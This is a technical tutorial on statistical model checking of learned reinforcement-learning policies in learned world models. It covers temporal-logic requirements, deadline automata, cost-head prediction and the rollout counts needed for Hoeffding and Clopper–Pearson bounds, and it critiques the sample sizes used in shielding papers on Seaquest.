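# Statistical model checking of learned policies in a learned world model: accuracy, cost and the choice of horizon

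## What is being checked, and with what tools

Statistical model checking estimates how likely a system is to break a stated requirement. It does this by simulating the system many times and reporting the fraction of runs that break the requirement, with a margin of error. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, the system is a policy acting in an environment. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action in each state. Often no exact simulator of the environment is available, and the runs then have to come from a learned world model, which is a model of the environment's dynamics that is estimated from data and can sample what happens next.

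In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that collects divers and can refill its limited oxygen supply only at the surface. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, impose the rule that once the submarine has picked up a diver, it must surface within 30 steps. The game is random in their set-up because at each step there is a one-in-four chance that the previous action repeats in place of the one the policy has just chosen. The same policy, from the same position, may therefore surface in time on one run and late on the next. The check estimates the probability that the policy breaks the rule by playing out many continuations in a learned model of the game and counting those in which it does.

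The requirement includes a 30-step deadline. The horizon, H, is the number of steps checked for a violation, which Goodall and Belardinelli set to 50 for this rule. An episode of the game lasts up to T = 27,000 steps, so one check covers a very small part of it.

### Decision processes and policies

The underlying model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S (some of them initial states), a set of actions A, a reward function, and a transition function P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The reward function matters for training the policy, but a safety check can ignore it.

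A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions, π(a | s). Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, only chance, and the MDP collapses into a Markov chain with transition probabilities

P_π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) use the Racetrack benchmark in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*. A car drives on a grid, and its state is mainly a position and a velocity. Nine actions change each component of the velocity by −1, 0 or +1. The road is slippery, so with probability 0.2 the action has no effect and the car keeps its old velocity. The probability of a crash depends on which actions are chosen, so it has no single value until a neural network fixes the action in every state. For example, if the network always accelerates to the right in some state, that state has exactly two successors,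 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The resulting crash probability applies only to that network and no longer applies if the network is retrained.

Comparing a policy's choices with an expert's, state by state, is not a reliable substitute for simulation, because a policy that matches the expert almost perfectly can still do badly in actual play. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives an example from Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. A learned policy could agree with the expert in every state but one, and in that one step into a hole. Gros and colleagues found a similar problem in Racetrack, where some networks were highly unsafe although this did not show in the standard measures of learning performance.

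### Writing down the requirement

Requirements refer to labels rather than to raw states. A labelling function L attaches to each state the set of basic facts that hold in it, such as *diver*, *surface* or *hit*. Logicians call these facts atomic propositions. To combine them with time and probability, model-checking software commonly uses probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). A bounded safety check needs only a small fragment of it:

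- A state condition Ψ combines labels with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "implies" (→). An example is ¬collision ∧ (red-light → stop).
- □≤n Ψ, "always Ψ within n steps", holds on a run if Ψ is true in the current state and in each of the next n states.
- ◇≤n Ψ, "eventually Ψ within n steps", holds on a run if Ψ is true in at least one of those states.
- P≥q(φ) holds in a state if the runs that start there satisfy φ with probability at least q.

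A run violates □≤n Ψ exactly when it satisfies ◇≤n ¬Ψ, so one can count either violations or successes, whichever is more convenient.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put these pieces together into a notion of bounded safety. With θ for the largest violation probability that the user accepts, the formula is

P≥1−θ(□≤H ¬violation),

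or in words: with probability at least 1 − θ, no violation in the next H steps. Write p_H for the true probability that the policy breaks the requirement within H steps. The formula is true exactly when p_H ≤ θ.

For a fixed θ, a longer horizon makes the check stricter, because p_H cannot decrease as H grows. If a policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation at every step, p_H is about 0.05 for H = 50 and about 0.63 for H = 1,000. With θ = 0.1, the policy passes at H = 50 and fails at H = 1,000.

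The diver rule doesn't quite fit this form. Its formula, □(diver → ◇≤30 surface), puts an "eventually" directly inside an "always", and PCTL requires a probability operator between nested time operators. The rule belongs to linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single runs. No label on the game state alone can mark a violation, because a snapshot of the submarine under water with a diver aboard does not show how long the diver has been there. An automaton solves this problem. It is a finite-state machine that reads the labels as the run proceeds, counts the steps, and enters a violation state when the deadline passes. *Violation* is then a label like any other, and the formula above applies.

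### Two kinds of learned world model

The simpler kind of world model is a table of visit frequencies. Whoever builds it records every transition the agent experiences, and estimates P(s′ | s, a) as the number of times action a in state s led to s′, divided by the number of times the agent took a in s. This works when the states are few enough to list. Mini Pacman, one of the test environments in *RECREG*, has 8,124 states and five actions, so its table needs 40,620 rows, one for each state-action pair. If the agent has never tried some pair, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the builder has to fill that row with a guess.

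Seaquest has far too many states for a table. The policy receives the screen as a 64 × 64 colour image, which is 12,288 numbers. The image is also not a Markov state, since one image is compatible with many underlying states of the game. For such cases Goodall and Belardinelli use DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system by Danijar Hafner and colleagues that trains its policy inside its own world model. That model replaces the image with a latent state, a compact summary of the history so far. The latent state consists of a recurrent part h, which a network computes deterministically from the previous latent state and action, and a random part z. During real play, an encoder infers z from h and the current image. A second network learns to predict the distribution of z from h alone.

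That second network makes rollouts (simulated runs of the policy in the world model) possible. The world model encodes the current image once. The policy then chooses an action from the latent state, and the model computes the next h and draws the next z from the predicted distribution. These steps repeat without any further images.

A weakness of the latent DreamerV3 version is that it must predict whether a simulated state counts as a violation, whereas each row of a table refers to a known state with known labels. In Goodall and Belardinelli's 2026 design, an extra network output called the cost head learns from real play to flag violations and replaces the automaton during rollouts. This can work only if the latent state carries the relevant information, because a variable missing from that state cannot affect the violation count, however many rollouts one draws. *How Well Do Latent World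 Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) identifies this requirement as a central assumption of safe control in latent space, and its experiments show that controllers can become unsafe when the assumption fails.

Some latent models are also poorly suited to counting bad rollouts. *JEPA-Shield* (2026), a safety layer for a robot-style planner, builds on LeWorldModel, which is trained with squared error to predict a single next latent state from a short history of latent states and actions. The prediction is deterministic, so two rollouts with the same start and the same actions are identical. The fraction of bad rollouts would therefore reflect randomness in the policy but not in the environment.

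### Exact and statistical checking

Exact model checking computes the violation probability numerically from the full table of transition probabilities, working backwards from the horizon H. Let v_k(s) be the probability of a violation within k steps from state s. With no steps left, v_0(s) is 1 if s carries the violation label and 0 otherwise. With k + 1 steps left, v_{k+1}(s) is still 1 in the violation states, and in every other state it is the average over successors, Σ_s′ P_π(s′ | s) v_k(s′). After H rounds, v_H gives the violation probability for every starting state, with no sampling error. Mature software exists for this computation. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, combine an MDP, a trained policy and a PCTL formula into a formal model and check it with the model checker Storm. The table is the obstacle, because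 the number of states multiplies with every variable in the system (the "state space explosion"), and a neural world model like DreamerV3 supplies no table. When the table comes from visit counts, the result is exact only for the learned model, which may be wrong.

Statistical model checking needs only a way to draw the next state. The user runs m rollouts and calculates the fraction that contain a violation. Except with some small probability δ, this fraction lies within a chosen distance of the true value in the system that produced the runs. Gros and colleagues point out that memory use stays constant regardless of the size of the state space, and that the method works even when the state space is infinite. The runs are independent, so they are easy to parallelise. However, the result has a chance δ of being wrong, applies to only one starting state at a time, and may need an enormous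 number of runs when violations are rare.

### The procedure, and where errors enter

A complete check of a learned policy in a learned world model goes as follows.

1. Label the states, and write the requirement as an automaton with a violation state.
2. Freeze the policy. Choose the starting state, the horizon H, the threshold θ and the failure probability δ.
3. Fit the world model to recorded transitions, and test it on transitions kept out of the fitting.
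4. Choose the number of rollouts m to suit δ and the precision you need.
5. Simulate one rollout. At each step the policy chooses an action, the world model samples the next state, and the automaton reads its labels. Stop at a violation or after H steps.
6. Repeat step 5 until you have m rollouts, and divide the number with a violation by m.
7. Accept the policy only if this fraction plus an allowance for error is at most θ.

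The allowance in step 7 can use up most of the threshold. In their 2023 experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli accepted a violation probability of 0.1, reserved 0.09 of that for error, and drew 512 rollouts. At most five of the 512 could contain a violation. (They applied the check to one proposed action at a time, as part of a shield, a component that replaces an action when the check fails. The arithmetic is the same.)

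The user usually wants to know the probability that the policy ever breaks the requirement in the real environment. Three kinds of error affect the estimate. The first is sampling error, because the fraction from step 6 differs by chance from the model's p_H, the violation probability in the learned model. More rollouts shrink this error, but they don't reduce the second kind, model error, which is the difference between the model's p_H and the true one. Model error also tends to build up with the horizon, because each simulated step starts from the result of the one before. The third is cut-off error, because a check with H = 50 will miss a policy that meets the requirement for 50 steps and fails on the sixtieth. Lengthening the horizon reduces cut-off error but tends to increase model error, and this conflict causes much of the difficulty in designing a check.

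### A short history

Statistical model checking developed in the early 2000s, when Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, among others, worked on probabilistic systems that one can run but not inspect. By 2014, the field had dedicated software, techniques for rare events, and versions for MDPs, all cited in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*.

Checking an MDP also requires deciding which policy to assume. One option is to cover all policies. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tests whether the highest probability that any policy can achieve stays below a bound, and uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm to search for the policy that achieves it. Its largest dice-rolling example, with 729 states, took two to four minutes.

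A trained network makes the question easier, because the network is the policy. Gros and colleagues, who first published their method in 2020, connected neural networks to an existing statistical model checker and estimated crash probabilities in Racetrack to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. But they had the rules of Racetrack in a formal modelling language. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that the method can treat the network as a black box but requires a formal, executable model of the environment.

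The use of learned models came from research on looking ahead during play. An early method for Atari agents, Bounded Prescience Shielding, queried a simulator of the game itself and in the worst case had to enumerate every possible path, which took a lot of computation even for H = 5. In 2022, He, León and Belardinelli moved the look-ahead into the latent space of a learned world model and reached a horizon of 15. Goodall and Belardinelli extended it to 30 in 2023, partly by using a learned estimate of future costs for the later steps. They also gave the PCTL formulation and bounds on the estimation error. Their requirements still concerned one state at a time, such as the rule in Seaquest that the submarine must not surface without a diver, get hit or run out of oxygen.

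*RECREG* (2026) introduced automata to handle requirements that depend on earlier events, like the diver deadline. In that paper, Goodall and Belardinelli prove safety guarantees for tabular world models. For the DreamerV3 version, they assume without proof that the learned dynamics are accurate enough for the guarantees to hold. In the tutorial slides *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli present sampling in a world model as an option for cases where the safety-relevant dynamics are unknown or too large to write down, and where "we do not need the output policy to be provably safe".

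## Writing the requirement as an automaton and running it beside each rollout

A rollout is a finite list of states, so it can only reveal violations that are certain after finitely many steps. The diver rule can be checked this way because a run has broken it once 30 steps pass after a pick-up without the submarine surfacing, whatever happens later. If the rule had no deadline and only required the submarine to surface "eventually", no rollout, however long, could prove a violation, because the submarine might still surface on the next step.

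### Bad prefixes and regular safety properties

The trace of a run is the sequence of its label sets, L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂) and so on. A bad prefix is a finite sequence of label sets that no continuation can turn into a satisfying trace. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of a safety property as one for which every violating trace starts with a bad prefix. For the diver rule, the shortest bad prefixes are a pick-up under water followed by 30 label sets without *surface*.

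A safety property is regular if a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) accepts exactly its bad prefixes. The automaton has a finite set of states Q, a starting state q_init, a transition function Δ and a set F of accepting states. When it reads a label set ℓ in state q, it moves to state Δ(q, ℓ). Reaching an accepting state means that the property has been violated. Since a bad prefix stays bad however it continues, F needs only one absorbing state.

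A finite automaton suffices whenever it has to distinguish only finitely many kinds of history. Two histories of the submarine with the same number of steps left on the deadline impose the same demands on the future, so they can share a state. Some safety properties require more memory. For example, "the submarine must never have surfaced more often than it has picked up divers" is not regular, because checking it requires a counter with no upper limit. Within a fixed horizon H, though, the counter can take only finitely many values. For the same reason, any requirement that can be decided within H steps has an automaton, though it may be enormous.

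Most users will start from a formula. Every safety property in LTL has a DFA for its bad prefixes, and there is a simple way to stay inside the safe part of the logic. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, allow labels, negated labels, "and", "or", "next" (○) and "always" (□), but no unlimited "eventually". A deadline still fits, because ◇≤30 surface is shorthand for

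surface ∨ ○(surface ∨ ○(surface ∨ …)),

with 30 "next" operators.

The automaton has to be deterministic. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening point out in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that translating LTL may produce a non-deterministic automaton, which generally can't be used for probabilistic model checking, and that making it deterministic can enlarge it dramatically. For a rule with one deadline, a deterministic automaton is easy enough to build by hand.

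### The automaton for the diver rule

The formula is □(diver → ◇≤30 surface). The automaton needs a state *idle* for when no deadline is running, a countdown w₃₀, w₂₉, …, w₁ whose index gives the number of steps left, and a state *violation*. On each new label set it applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. In *violation*, stay there.
2. If the label set contains *surface*, go to *idle*.
3. In *idle*, go to w₃₀ if the label set contains *diver*, and otherwise stay.
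4. In w_k, go to w_{k−1}, or to *violation* if k = 1.

Rule 2 comes before rule 3 because ◇≤30 includes the current step, so a submarine that picks up a diver at the surface has already complied. One countdown is enough even if the submarine collects several divers on one trip, because surfacing by the first diver's deadline also meets the later ones.

That makes 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 states for the formula as printed, and d + 2 states for a deadline of d steps. Goodall and Belardinelli give 31 states in the main text of *RECREG* and 32 in its appendix, without explaining the difference. Leaving the violation state out of the count would give 31 and is harmless. Treating the pick-up step as the first of the 30 would also give 31, but it shortens the countdown by one step and changes the rule, so that a submarine surfacing exactly 30 steps after the pick-up would be in breach.

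### The product chain

The pairs (s, q) of a game state and an automaton state, called product states, form a Markov chain of their own. For a policy that may look at both parts, its transition probabilities are

P⊗((s′, q′) | (s, q)) = Σ_a π(a | s, q) P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = Δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The chain starts in (s₀, Δ(q_init, L(s₀))), so the automaton has already read the labels of the first state.

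The probability of breaking the requirement within H steps equals the probability that this chain reaches a violation state within H steps. Goodall and Belardinelli prove the version without a time limit by adapting a textbook theorem. Because the automaton is deterministic, each run s₀, s₁, s₂, … of the environment has exactly one sequence of automaton states q₀, q₁, q₂, …, so the runs of the environment and the runs of the product match one to one. Matching runs have the same probability because the automaton adds no randomness. For example, a transition of probability 0.8 followed by one of 0.2 has probability 0.16 in both chains. A run has broken the requirement by step H exactly when one of its prefixes up to that step is bad, which is exactly when the automaton has entered *violation* by then. Both events therefore have probability p_H.

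The reduction turns a question about histories into a question about reaching a state, which the methods from the previous section can answer. The exact backward computation works on pairs instead of states. The argument doesn't depend on where the transition probabilities came from, so it also holds inside a learned model, with the model's p_H in place of the true one. Reed and Lahijanian use the same step for systems with continuous states. They learn the one-step dynamics from data, divide the state space into finitely many regions, and combine the result with an automaton for the negated requirement.

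### Tracking one automaton state per rollout

Statistical checking never needs the product chain written out. Each rollout carries one extra variable, which holds the automaton's current state. Hasanbeig and colleagues use the term "on the fly" for tracking the current state of a structure this way without building the structure.

```
input: world model, policy π, labelling L, automaton (Δ, F),
       start pair (s, q), horizon H, number of rollouts m
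       # q has already read the labels of s

count ← 0
repeat m times:
    x ← s;  r ← q;  k ← 0
    while r is not in F and k < H:
        a ← sample from π(· | x, r)
        x ← sample from model(· | x, a)
        r ← Δ(r, L(x))
        k ← k + 1
    if r is in F:
        count ← count + 1
return count / m
```

Stopping a rollout at the first violation doesn't change its result, because the automaton can never leave the violation state. A rollout that runs to the end makes H transitions and visits H + 1 states, including the start. The start value q comes from a separate copy of the automaton, which runs beside the real environment from the first step of the episode.

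A shortened diver rule with a deadline of 3 steps is small enough to trace by hand. Its automaton has five states: *idle*, w₃, w₂, w₁ and *violation*. Let H = 6, and suppose that one rollout produces these labels:

| Step | Labels | Automaton state after reading them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | idle |
| 1 | diver | w₃ |
| 2 | diver | w₂ |
| 3 | diver | w₁ |
| 4 | diver | violation |

The label *diver* stays on while the diver is aboard, but only its first occurrence starts the countdown. The rollout stops at step 4 without simulating steps 5 and 6, and adds 1 to the count. If the submarine had surfaced at step 4, the automaton would have returned to *idle*. A new pick-up at step 5 could then have brought it no further than w₂ by step 6, so the rollout would have added 0. With the real 30-step deadline, a rollout that starts in *idle* needs at least 31 steps to reach *violation*, so a useful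 horizon must be at least that long.

### What this saves

One of the test environments in *RECREG* is a 15 × 15 grid with coloured cells, 225 states and five actions. Its hardest rule requires an agent that has reached a cell marked B to reach a cell marked M and stay there for two steps, all within 10 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli report that the automaton for this rule has 22 states.

The full product has 225 × 22 = 4,950 states. The learned model of the grid is a table with 225 × 5 = 1,125 rows, one for each state and action, while the product's table would have 24,750 rows. If every row lists a probability for every possible next state, the table grows from 253,125 entries to about 122.5 million. On-the-fly tracking keeps the small table and adds an 88-entry table for the automaton (22 states times the four combinations of B and M). Storing only the non-zero probabilities would make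 the large table much smaller, since most cells have few successors, but it would still have 22 times as many rows as the grid's table.

Those extra rows would hold no new information, because the 22 copies of a row describe the same movement on the grid and differ only in the automaton part. The data needed to learn the model therefore does not grow with the automaton either. *RECREG* updates its transition table from plain (s, a, s′) records, while its policies use product states.

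*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) built the product of the specification automaton and a simplified environment, which had 602 states in the running example even after all error states were merged into one and all permanently safe states into another. Exact checkers can also reduce the number of states they build. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) describes a tool that starts from the initial state, looks up the policy's action in each state it reaches, and adds only that action's successors. It still has to store every reachable state, whereas a rollout stores only its current pair.

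### Predicting violations with a cost head

The procedure above needs the label L(x) of every simulated state. DreamerV3's latent states have no labels, so the cost head has to predict violations instead.

In their 2023 method, Goodall and Belardinelli trained the cost head towards 0 in states that satisfy the safety condition and towards a constant C > 0 in states that don't. They preferred a real-valued prediction to a yes-or-no classifier because it can spread the uncertainty about a violation over several consecutive steps. (*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) likewise replaced an earlier method's safe-or-unsafe labelling function with a cost predictor.) They counted a rollout as safe if the sum of its predicted costs, discounted by a factor γ per step, stayed below γ^(H−1)·C. With correct costs this test is sound, because even a single violation at the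 last step contributes that much.

The sum accumulates errors in the predicted costs. Suppose the cost head outputs 0.04·C in every harmless state. Over 30 steps these errors add up to 1.2·C before discounting, so with γ close to 1 a safe rollout counts as a violation. Over 15 steps they add up to 0.6·C and the rollout passes. The verdict on the same behaviour therefore depends on the horizon, because a longer rollout accumulates more error.

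The 2026 version has to handle rules that depend on history. During real play, Goodall and Belardinelli run the true automaton and store a 1 whenever it is in an accepting state and a 0 otherwise. The cost head learns to predict these values from the latent state. The algorithm takes the largest predicted cost in each rollout and averages these maxima across rollouts. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that the latent state summarises the history, so it can learn to carry the automaton's memory without anyone building the product.

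That is plausible for the diver rule but difficult, because the latent state has to encode the exact number of steps since the pick-up, for up to 30 steps. The training sequences are 64 steps long, so a whole countdown can fit inside one. However, the training objective doesn't force the count to be exact, and violations are rare, so few training examples show a deadline running out.

When the cost head errs, the reduction from the previous pages no longer applies. The average then estimates how strongly the network predicts a violation, which may differ from the model's p_H, and drawing more rollouts doesn't remove that difference. Suppose a policy breaks the rule in 1.2% of simulated runs and the threshold θ is 0.01. If the cost head misses a quarter of those violations and is otherwise perfect, the average tends to 0.009 and the policy passes. Conversely, a policy that never breaks the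 rule fails if the largest predicted cost in every rollout is 0.02, because the average is then also 0.02.

A middle course is to train the world model to predict the labels *diver* and *surface*, and to run the real automaton on the predictions. The countdown is then exact, and only the labels can be wrong. Changing the deadline from 30 steps to 20 means editing the automaton, whereas a cost head would need new targets and retraining. But one false *surface* resets the countdown and can hide a violation. If the label predictor makes that mistake in 1% of underwater steps, independently, it hides about 26% of the true violations, since 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26. For rules with long memory and labels that are easy to predict, this still looks like the better design, because the user can test each label separately on recorded play.

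### Common mistakes

The most damaging mistake is probably to restart the automaton at every check. Suppose the submarine has carried a diver for 25 steps when the check begins, so the correct start state is w₅. A restarted automaton reads *diver* and goes to w₃₀, so the check allows 55 steps in total. If *diver* marks only the moment of pick-up, the restarted automaton goes to *idle* and the obligation disappears.

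The opposite problem can occur at the start of an episode, where the automaton may skip a label set. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues define a product that starts in the pair (s_init, q_init) and then reads the labels of each new state, so it never reads those of the first. The formal definition of the product in *RECREG* also starts from the unread initial state, although its theorem starts one label later. The difference is harmless unless the first state carries relevant labels, in which case the automaton misses a pick-up at step 0.

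Similar mistakes are easy to make with deadlines, as the 31 and 32 states show. A policy that always surfaces on the last permitted step has a violation probability of 0 under one reading and 1 under the other. Confusing steps with frames also changes the deadline. In the Seaquest experiments each action lasts four frames, so 30 steps are 120 frames. If the user means 30 steps but the automaton counts 30 frames, the deadline is four times too strict. A simple precaution is to test the automaton on hand-written label sequences before using it. Sequences that surface 29 and 30 steps after the pick-up should pass, and one that surfaces after 31 should fail.

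Even specialists can write formulas that don't mean what they intended. One grid rule in *RECREG* requires an agent that reaches a B cell to stay there for one additional step. Goodall and Belardinelli print it as (¬B ∧ XB) → XB, where X means "in the next step". The right-hand side repeats part of the left-hand side, so every run satisfies the formula. The right-hand side should be XXB. Their experiments evidently used an automaton for the English wording, because ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the rule, scored a safety probability of 0.000 on it in the larger grid. In an example from Reed and Lahijanian, a system that visits p₁ must not visit it again until it has seen p₂ or 10 steps have passed. Their formula is □(p₁ → (¬p₁ U≤10 p₂) ∨ (□≤10 ¬p₁)), where U≤10 means "until, within 10 steps". Under the usual definitions both operators include the current step, so the first visit to p₁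 violates the formula unless p₂ holds at the same time. Adding a "next" after the arrow would fix it.

A label can have the wrong meaning even when the code computes it correctly. For example, "has picked up a diver" is an event, while "has a diver aboard" is a condition that lasts. If the submarine can surface and dive again with a diver still aboard, only the second reading starts a new countdown.

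A policy may also need the automaton state as an input. With two steps left, the submarine should head straight up, while with 28 steps left it has time to collect another diver. A policy that receives only the current game state must act the same way in both cases. Gross notes that such memoryless policies are enough to reach the best possible probability for simple "eventually" and "until" properties, but a deadline generally removes that guarantee. If the policy was trained without the automaton state, the check is still valid, though the violation probability may be high. It is an error, however, to train the policy with the automaton state and then omit it from the rollouts or replace it with a constant, because the check then measures a different policy from the one that will act.

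Nested probability operators are a more basic obstacle. The full grammar of PCTL allows formulas such as

P≥0.9(□≤50 P≥0.95(◇≤30 surface)).

This requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the submarine spends the next 50 steps only in states from which it has at least a 95% chance of surfacing within 30 steps. An automaton that reads ordinary labels cannot check the 95% condition, because it depends on all the runs that could start from a state, and a single rollout shows only one of them.

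Sampling the inner condition separately can take up to 13.4 million inner rollouts, given 512 outer rollouts of 51 states each and 512 inner rollouts from every state. Each inner verdict can also be wrong, especially where the true probability is close to 95%, and a single wrong verdict can change the result of an outer rollout. In a small tabular model, it is better to compute the inner probability exactly for every state, attach the answer as a new label, and sample only the outer layer. Gross builds state conditions only from labels and state variables, so the problem doesn't arise. It doesn't arise for the bounded safety formula P≥1−θ(□≤H ¬violation) either, because the formula's only probability operator is at the front.

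## How many rollouts to draw and how to read the count

A rollout either contains a violation or it doesn't, so it is like one toss of a biased coin that lands on "violation" with probability p (short for the model's p_H in this section). The tosses are independent as long as every rollout uses fresh random numbers. If k of the m rollouts contain a violation, the user needs to know how far p could plausibly lie above k/m. Model error adds to this sampling error.

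### The sample size from Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality (1963) limits the chance that an average of m independent values between 0 and 1 lands far from its expected value. For a margin η it gives

Pr(|k/m − p| ≥ η) ≤ 2·exp(−2mη²).

The user wants this chance to be at most δ. Setting the right-hand side to at most δ and taking logarithms gives the sample size:

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2η²).

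Goodall and Belardinelli prove this formula for their check. With η = δ = 0.01, it gives ln(200)/0.0002, which rounds up to 26,492 rollouts.

The formula does not include the horizon H or the number of states. A rollout of 1,000 steps gives one yes-or-no result, just as a rollout of 50 steps does, and the inequality uses only these results. A longer horizon can raise p and makes each rollout slower to simulate, but it doesn't change the number of rollouts needed for a given margin.

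Halving η quadruples m, but lowering δ raises m much less, because m grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.0001, for example, raises m from 26,492 to 49,518. This helps users who make many checks. A shield in Seaquest checks an action at every step, up to 27,000 times per episode, so with δ = 0.01 per check, as many as 270 checks could be wrong on average. The chance of any error in the episode is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the individual checks, so setting δ = 0.01/27,000 for each check keeps that chance to at most 0.01. This takes about 77,500 rollouts per check, less than three times as many as with δ = 0.01.

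Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because its bound does not depend on p. It has to hold even at p = 0.5, where the variance of k/m, p(1 − p)/m, is largest. At p = 0.01 the variance is about 25 times smaller. Safety checks nearly always concern small p, so a bound that depends on p can be much tighter for them.

### An exact bound from the count

Clopper and Pearson's method (1934) works directly with the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count. Its upper bound is the value p_up at which the chance of seeing k or fewer violations has dropped to δ:

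Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(m, i) · p_up^i · (1 − p_up)^(m−i) = δ.

Any p above p_up would have made such a low count less likely than δ. The statement "p ≤ p_up" is therefore wrong with probability at most δ, whatever p is. Statistical libraries solve the equation through the beta distribution. In Python's SciPy, for k < m, the bound is

```
beta.ppf(1 - delta, k + 1, m - k)
```

With no violations at all, the equation shrinks to (1 − p_up)^m = δ. Requiring p_up ≤ θ then gives the zero-violation rule:

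m ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − θ)) ≈ ln(1/δ) / θ.

For θ = δ = 0.01 this is 459 rollouts. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality would need 23,026 clean rollouts for the same conclusion. That is about 1/(2θ) times as many, so the advantage of the exact bound grows as θ shrinks. At δ = 0.05, the exact bound needs about 3/θ rollouts.

The zero-violation rule has a drawback, which is that good policies often fail it. A policy with p = 0.001 is ten times safer than θ = 0.01 requires, yet it produces at least one violation in 459 rollouts 37% of the time. Allowing a few violations fixes this at the price of more rollouts. All the tests below have θ = δ = 0.01:

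| Violations allowed | Rollouts needed | Chance that a policy with p = 0.001 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 459 | 63% |
| 1 | 662 | 86% |
| 2 | 838 | 95% |
| 5 | 1,307 | 99.8% |

The user has to pick a row before drawing the first rollout.

### The 512-rollout example

For their 2026 experiments with DreamerV3, Goodall and Belardinelli list m = 512 rollouts, an approximation error of 0.01, δ = 0.01 and a threshold θ = 0.01 for each step. These numbers don't fit together. Hoeffding's inequality needs 26,492 rollouts for a margin of 0.01, about 52 times as many. At m = 512 its margin is

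√(ln 200 / 1,024) ≈ 0.072,

which is seven times the threshold. By that standard even a perfectly clean set of rollouts could not show that p is below 0.01.

The exact bound is kinder. The printed algorithm replaces the proposed action only when the average over the rollouts exceeds θ, with no allowance for sampling error, so it accepts any count up to five. (Strictly, it averages the outputs of the cost head. The counts below assume that those outputs are clear zeros and ones.)

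| Violations in 512 | Fraction | Exact upper bound on p (99%) | Printed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0090 | accept |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0129 | accept |
| 5 | 0.0098 | 0.0254 | accept |
| 6 | 0.0117 | 0.0282 | replace |

Only a count of zero violations supports the claim that p is at most 0.01, and it does so narrowly. If the user splits δ between an upper and a lower bound, the upper bound for zero violations rises to 0.0103, so even a count of zero no longer supports the claim. A safety check can reasonably use all of δ for the upper bound, because only an underestimate of the risk is dangerous.

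Five violations, at the other end of the accepted range, are compatible with a p of 0.025. A policy with p = 0.015 passes the printed rule in about 22% of checks, and one with p = 0.02, twice the threshold, passes in about 6%.

The proof behind the tabular guarantee requires far more rollouts than the printed rule. It allots half of the margin to model error and half to sampling error, which raises the requirement to 2·ln(2/δ)/η², or about 106,000 rollouts. The test then accepts only if the fraction of violations is at most θ minus the margin. With both set to 0.01, that limit is zero, so a single violation in 106,000 rollouts would cause rejection. This is much stricter than necessary, because by the exact bound, 106,000 clean rollouts would put p below about 0.00004.

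In 2023, Goodall and Belardinelli used the same cut-off for a much weaker claim, with a threshold of 0.1 and a margin of 0.09. If the whole margin were available for sampling error, Hoeffding's inequality would give a failure probability of only 0.0005. Their theorem for learned models again reserves half the margin for model error, which leaves 0.045 for sampling error and raises the failure probability to about 0.25. The exact bound is tighter here too. With five violations, it puts p below 0.025 with 99% confidence, leaving 0.075 of the permitted 0.1 for model error. The same evidence therefore comfortably supports the sampling part of the 2023 claim, but not the sampling part of the 2026 claim.

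This doesn't affect the violation rates that Goodall and Belardinelli report, because they measured those in real play. But it means the 0.01 in their settings is a tuning value, not a guaranteed level. Raising m to 1,307 and keeping the limit of five violations would close the sampling gap, with about 2.6 times as many rollouts. Keeping m = 512 and accepting only sets with no violations would also close it, but the shield would then override a policy with p = 0.001 in about 40% of checks.

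### What tighter intervals save

Hoeffding's inequality remains the default in much of the field. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, survey the alternatives and conclude that statistical model checkers should stop using it for probabilities of this kind. In their introductory example, a die of unknown bias is thrown five times and never shows a 1. At δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.55 on the probability of a 1, while the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval gives 0.45.

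They recommend two replacements. The Clopper–Pearson interval tends to be narrower when the observed fraction is close to 0 or 1, which makes it the natural choice for safety checks. When the fraction is close to one half, they prefer the Wilson score interval with continuity correction, a normal approximation adjusted to keep its error rate below δ.

On models from a standard benchmark collection, either replacement cut the number of samples by a factor of between 1.20 and 1.44. This is much less than the factor of 50 above because Meggendorfer and colleagues computed the saving for the worst case, an observed fraction of one half, where Hoeffding's inequality is tightest. They also divided δ among all the transitions of a model, and the saving shrinks as δ does. For very narrow intervals around one half, their formula for the ratio is 2·ln(2/δ)/z², where z is the 1 − δ/2 quantile of the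 standard normal distribution. It gives about 1.6 at δ = 0.01 and 1.4 at δ = 0.001.

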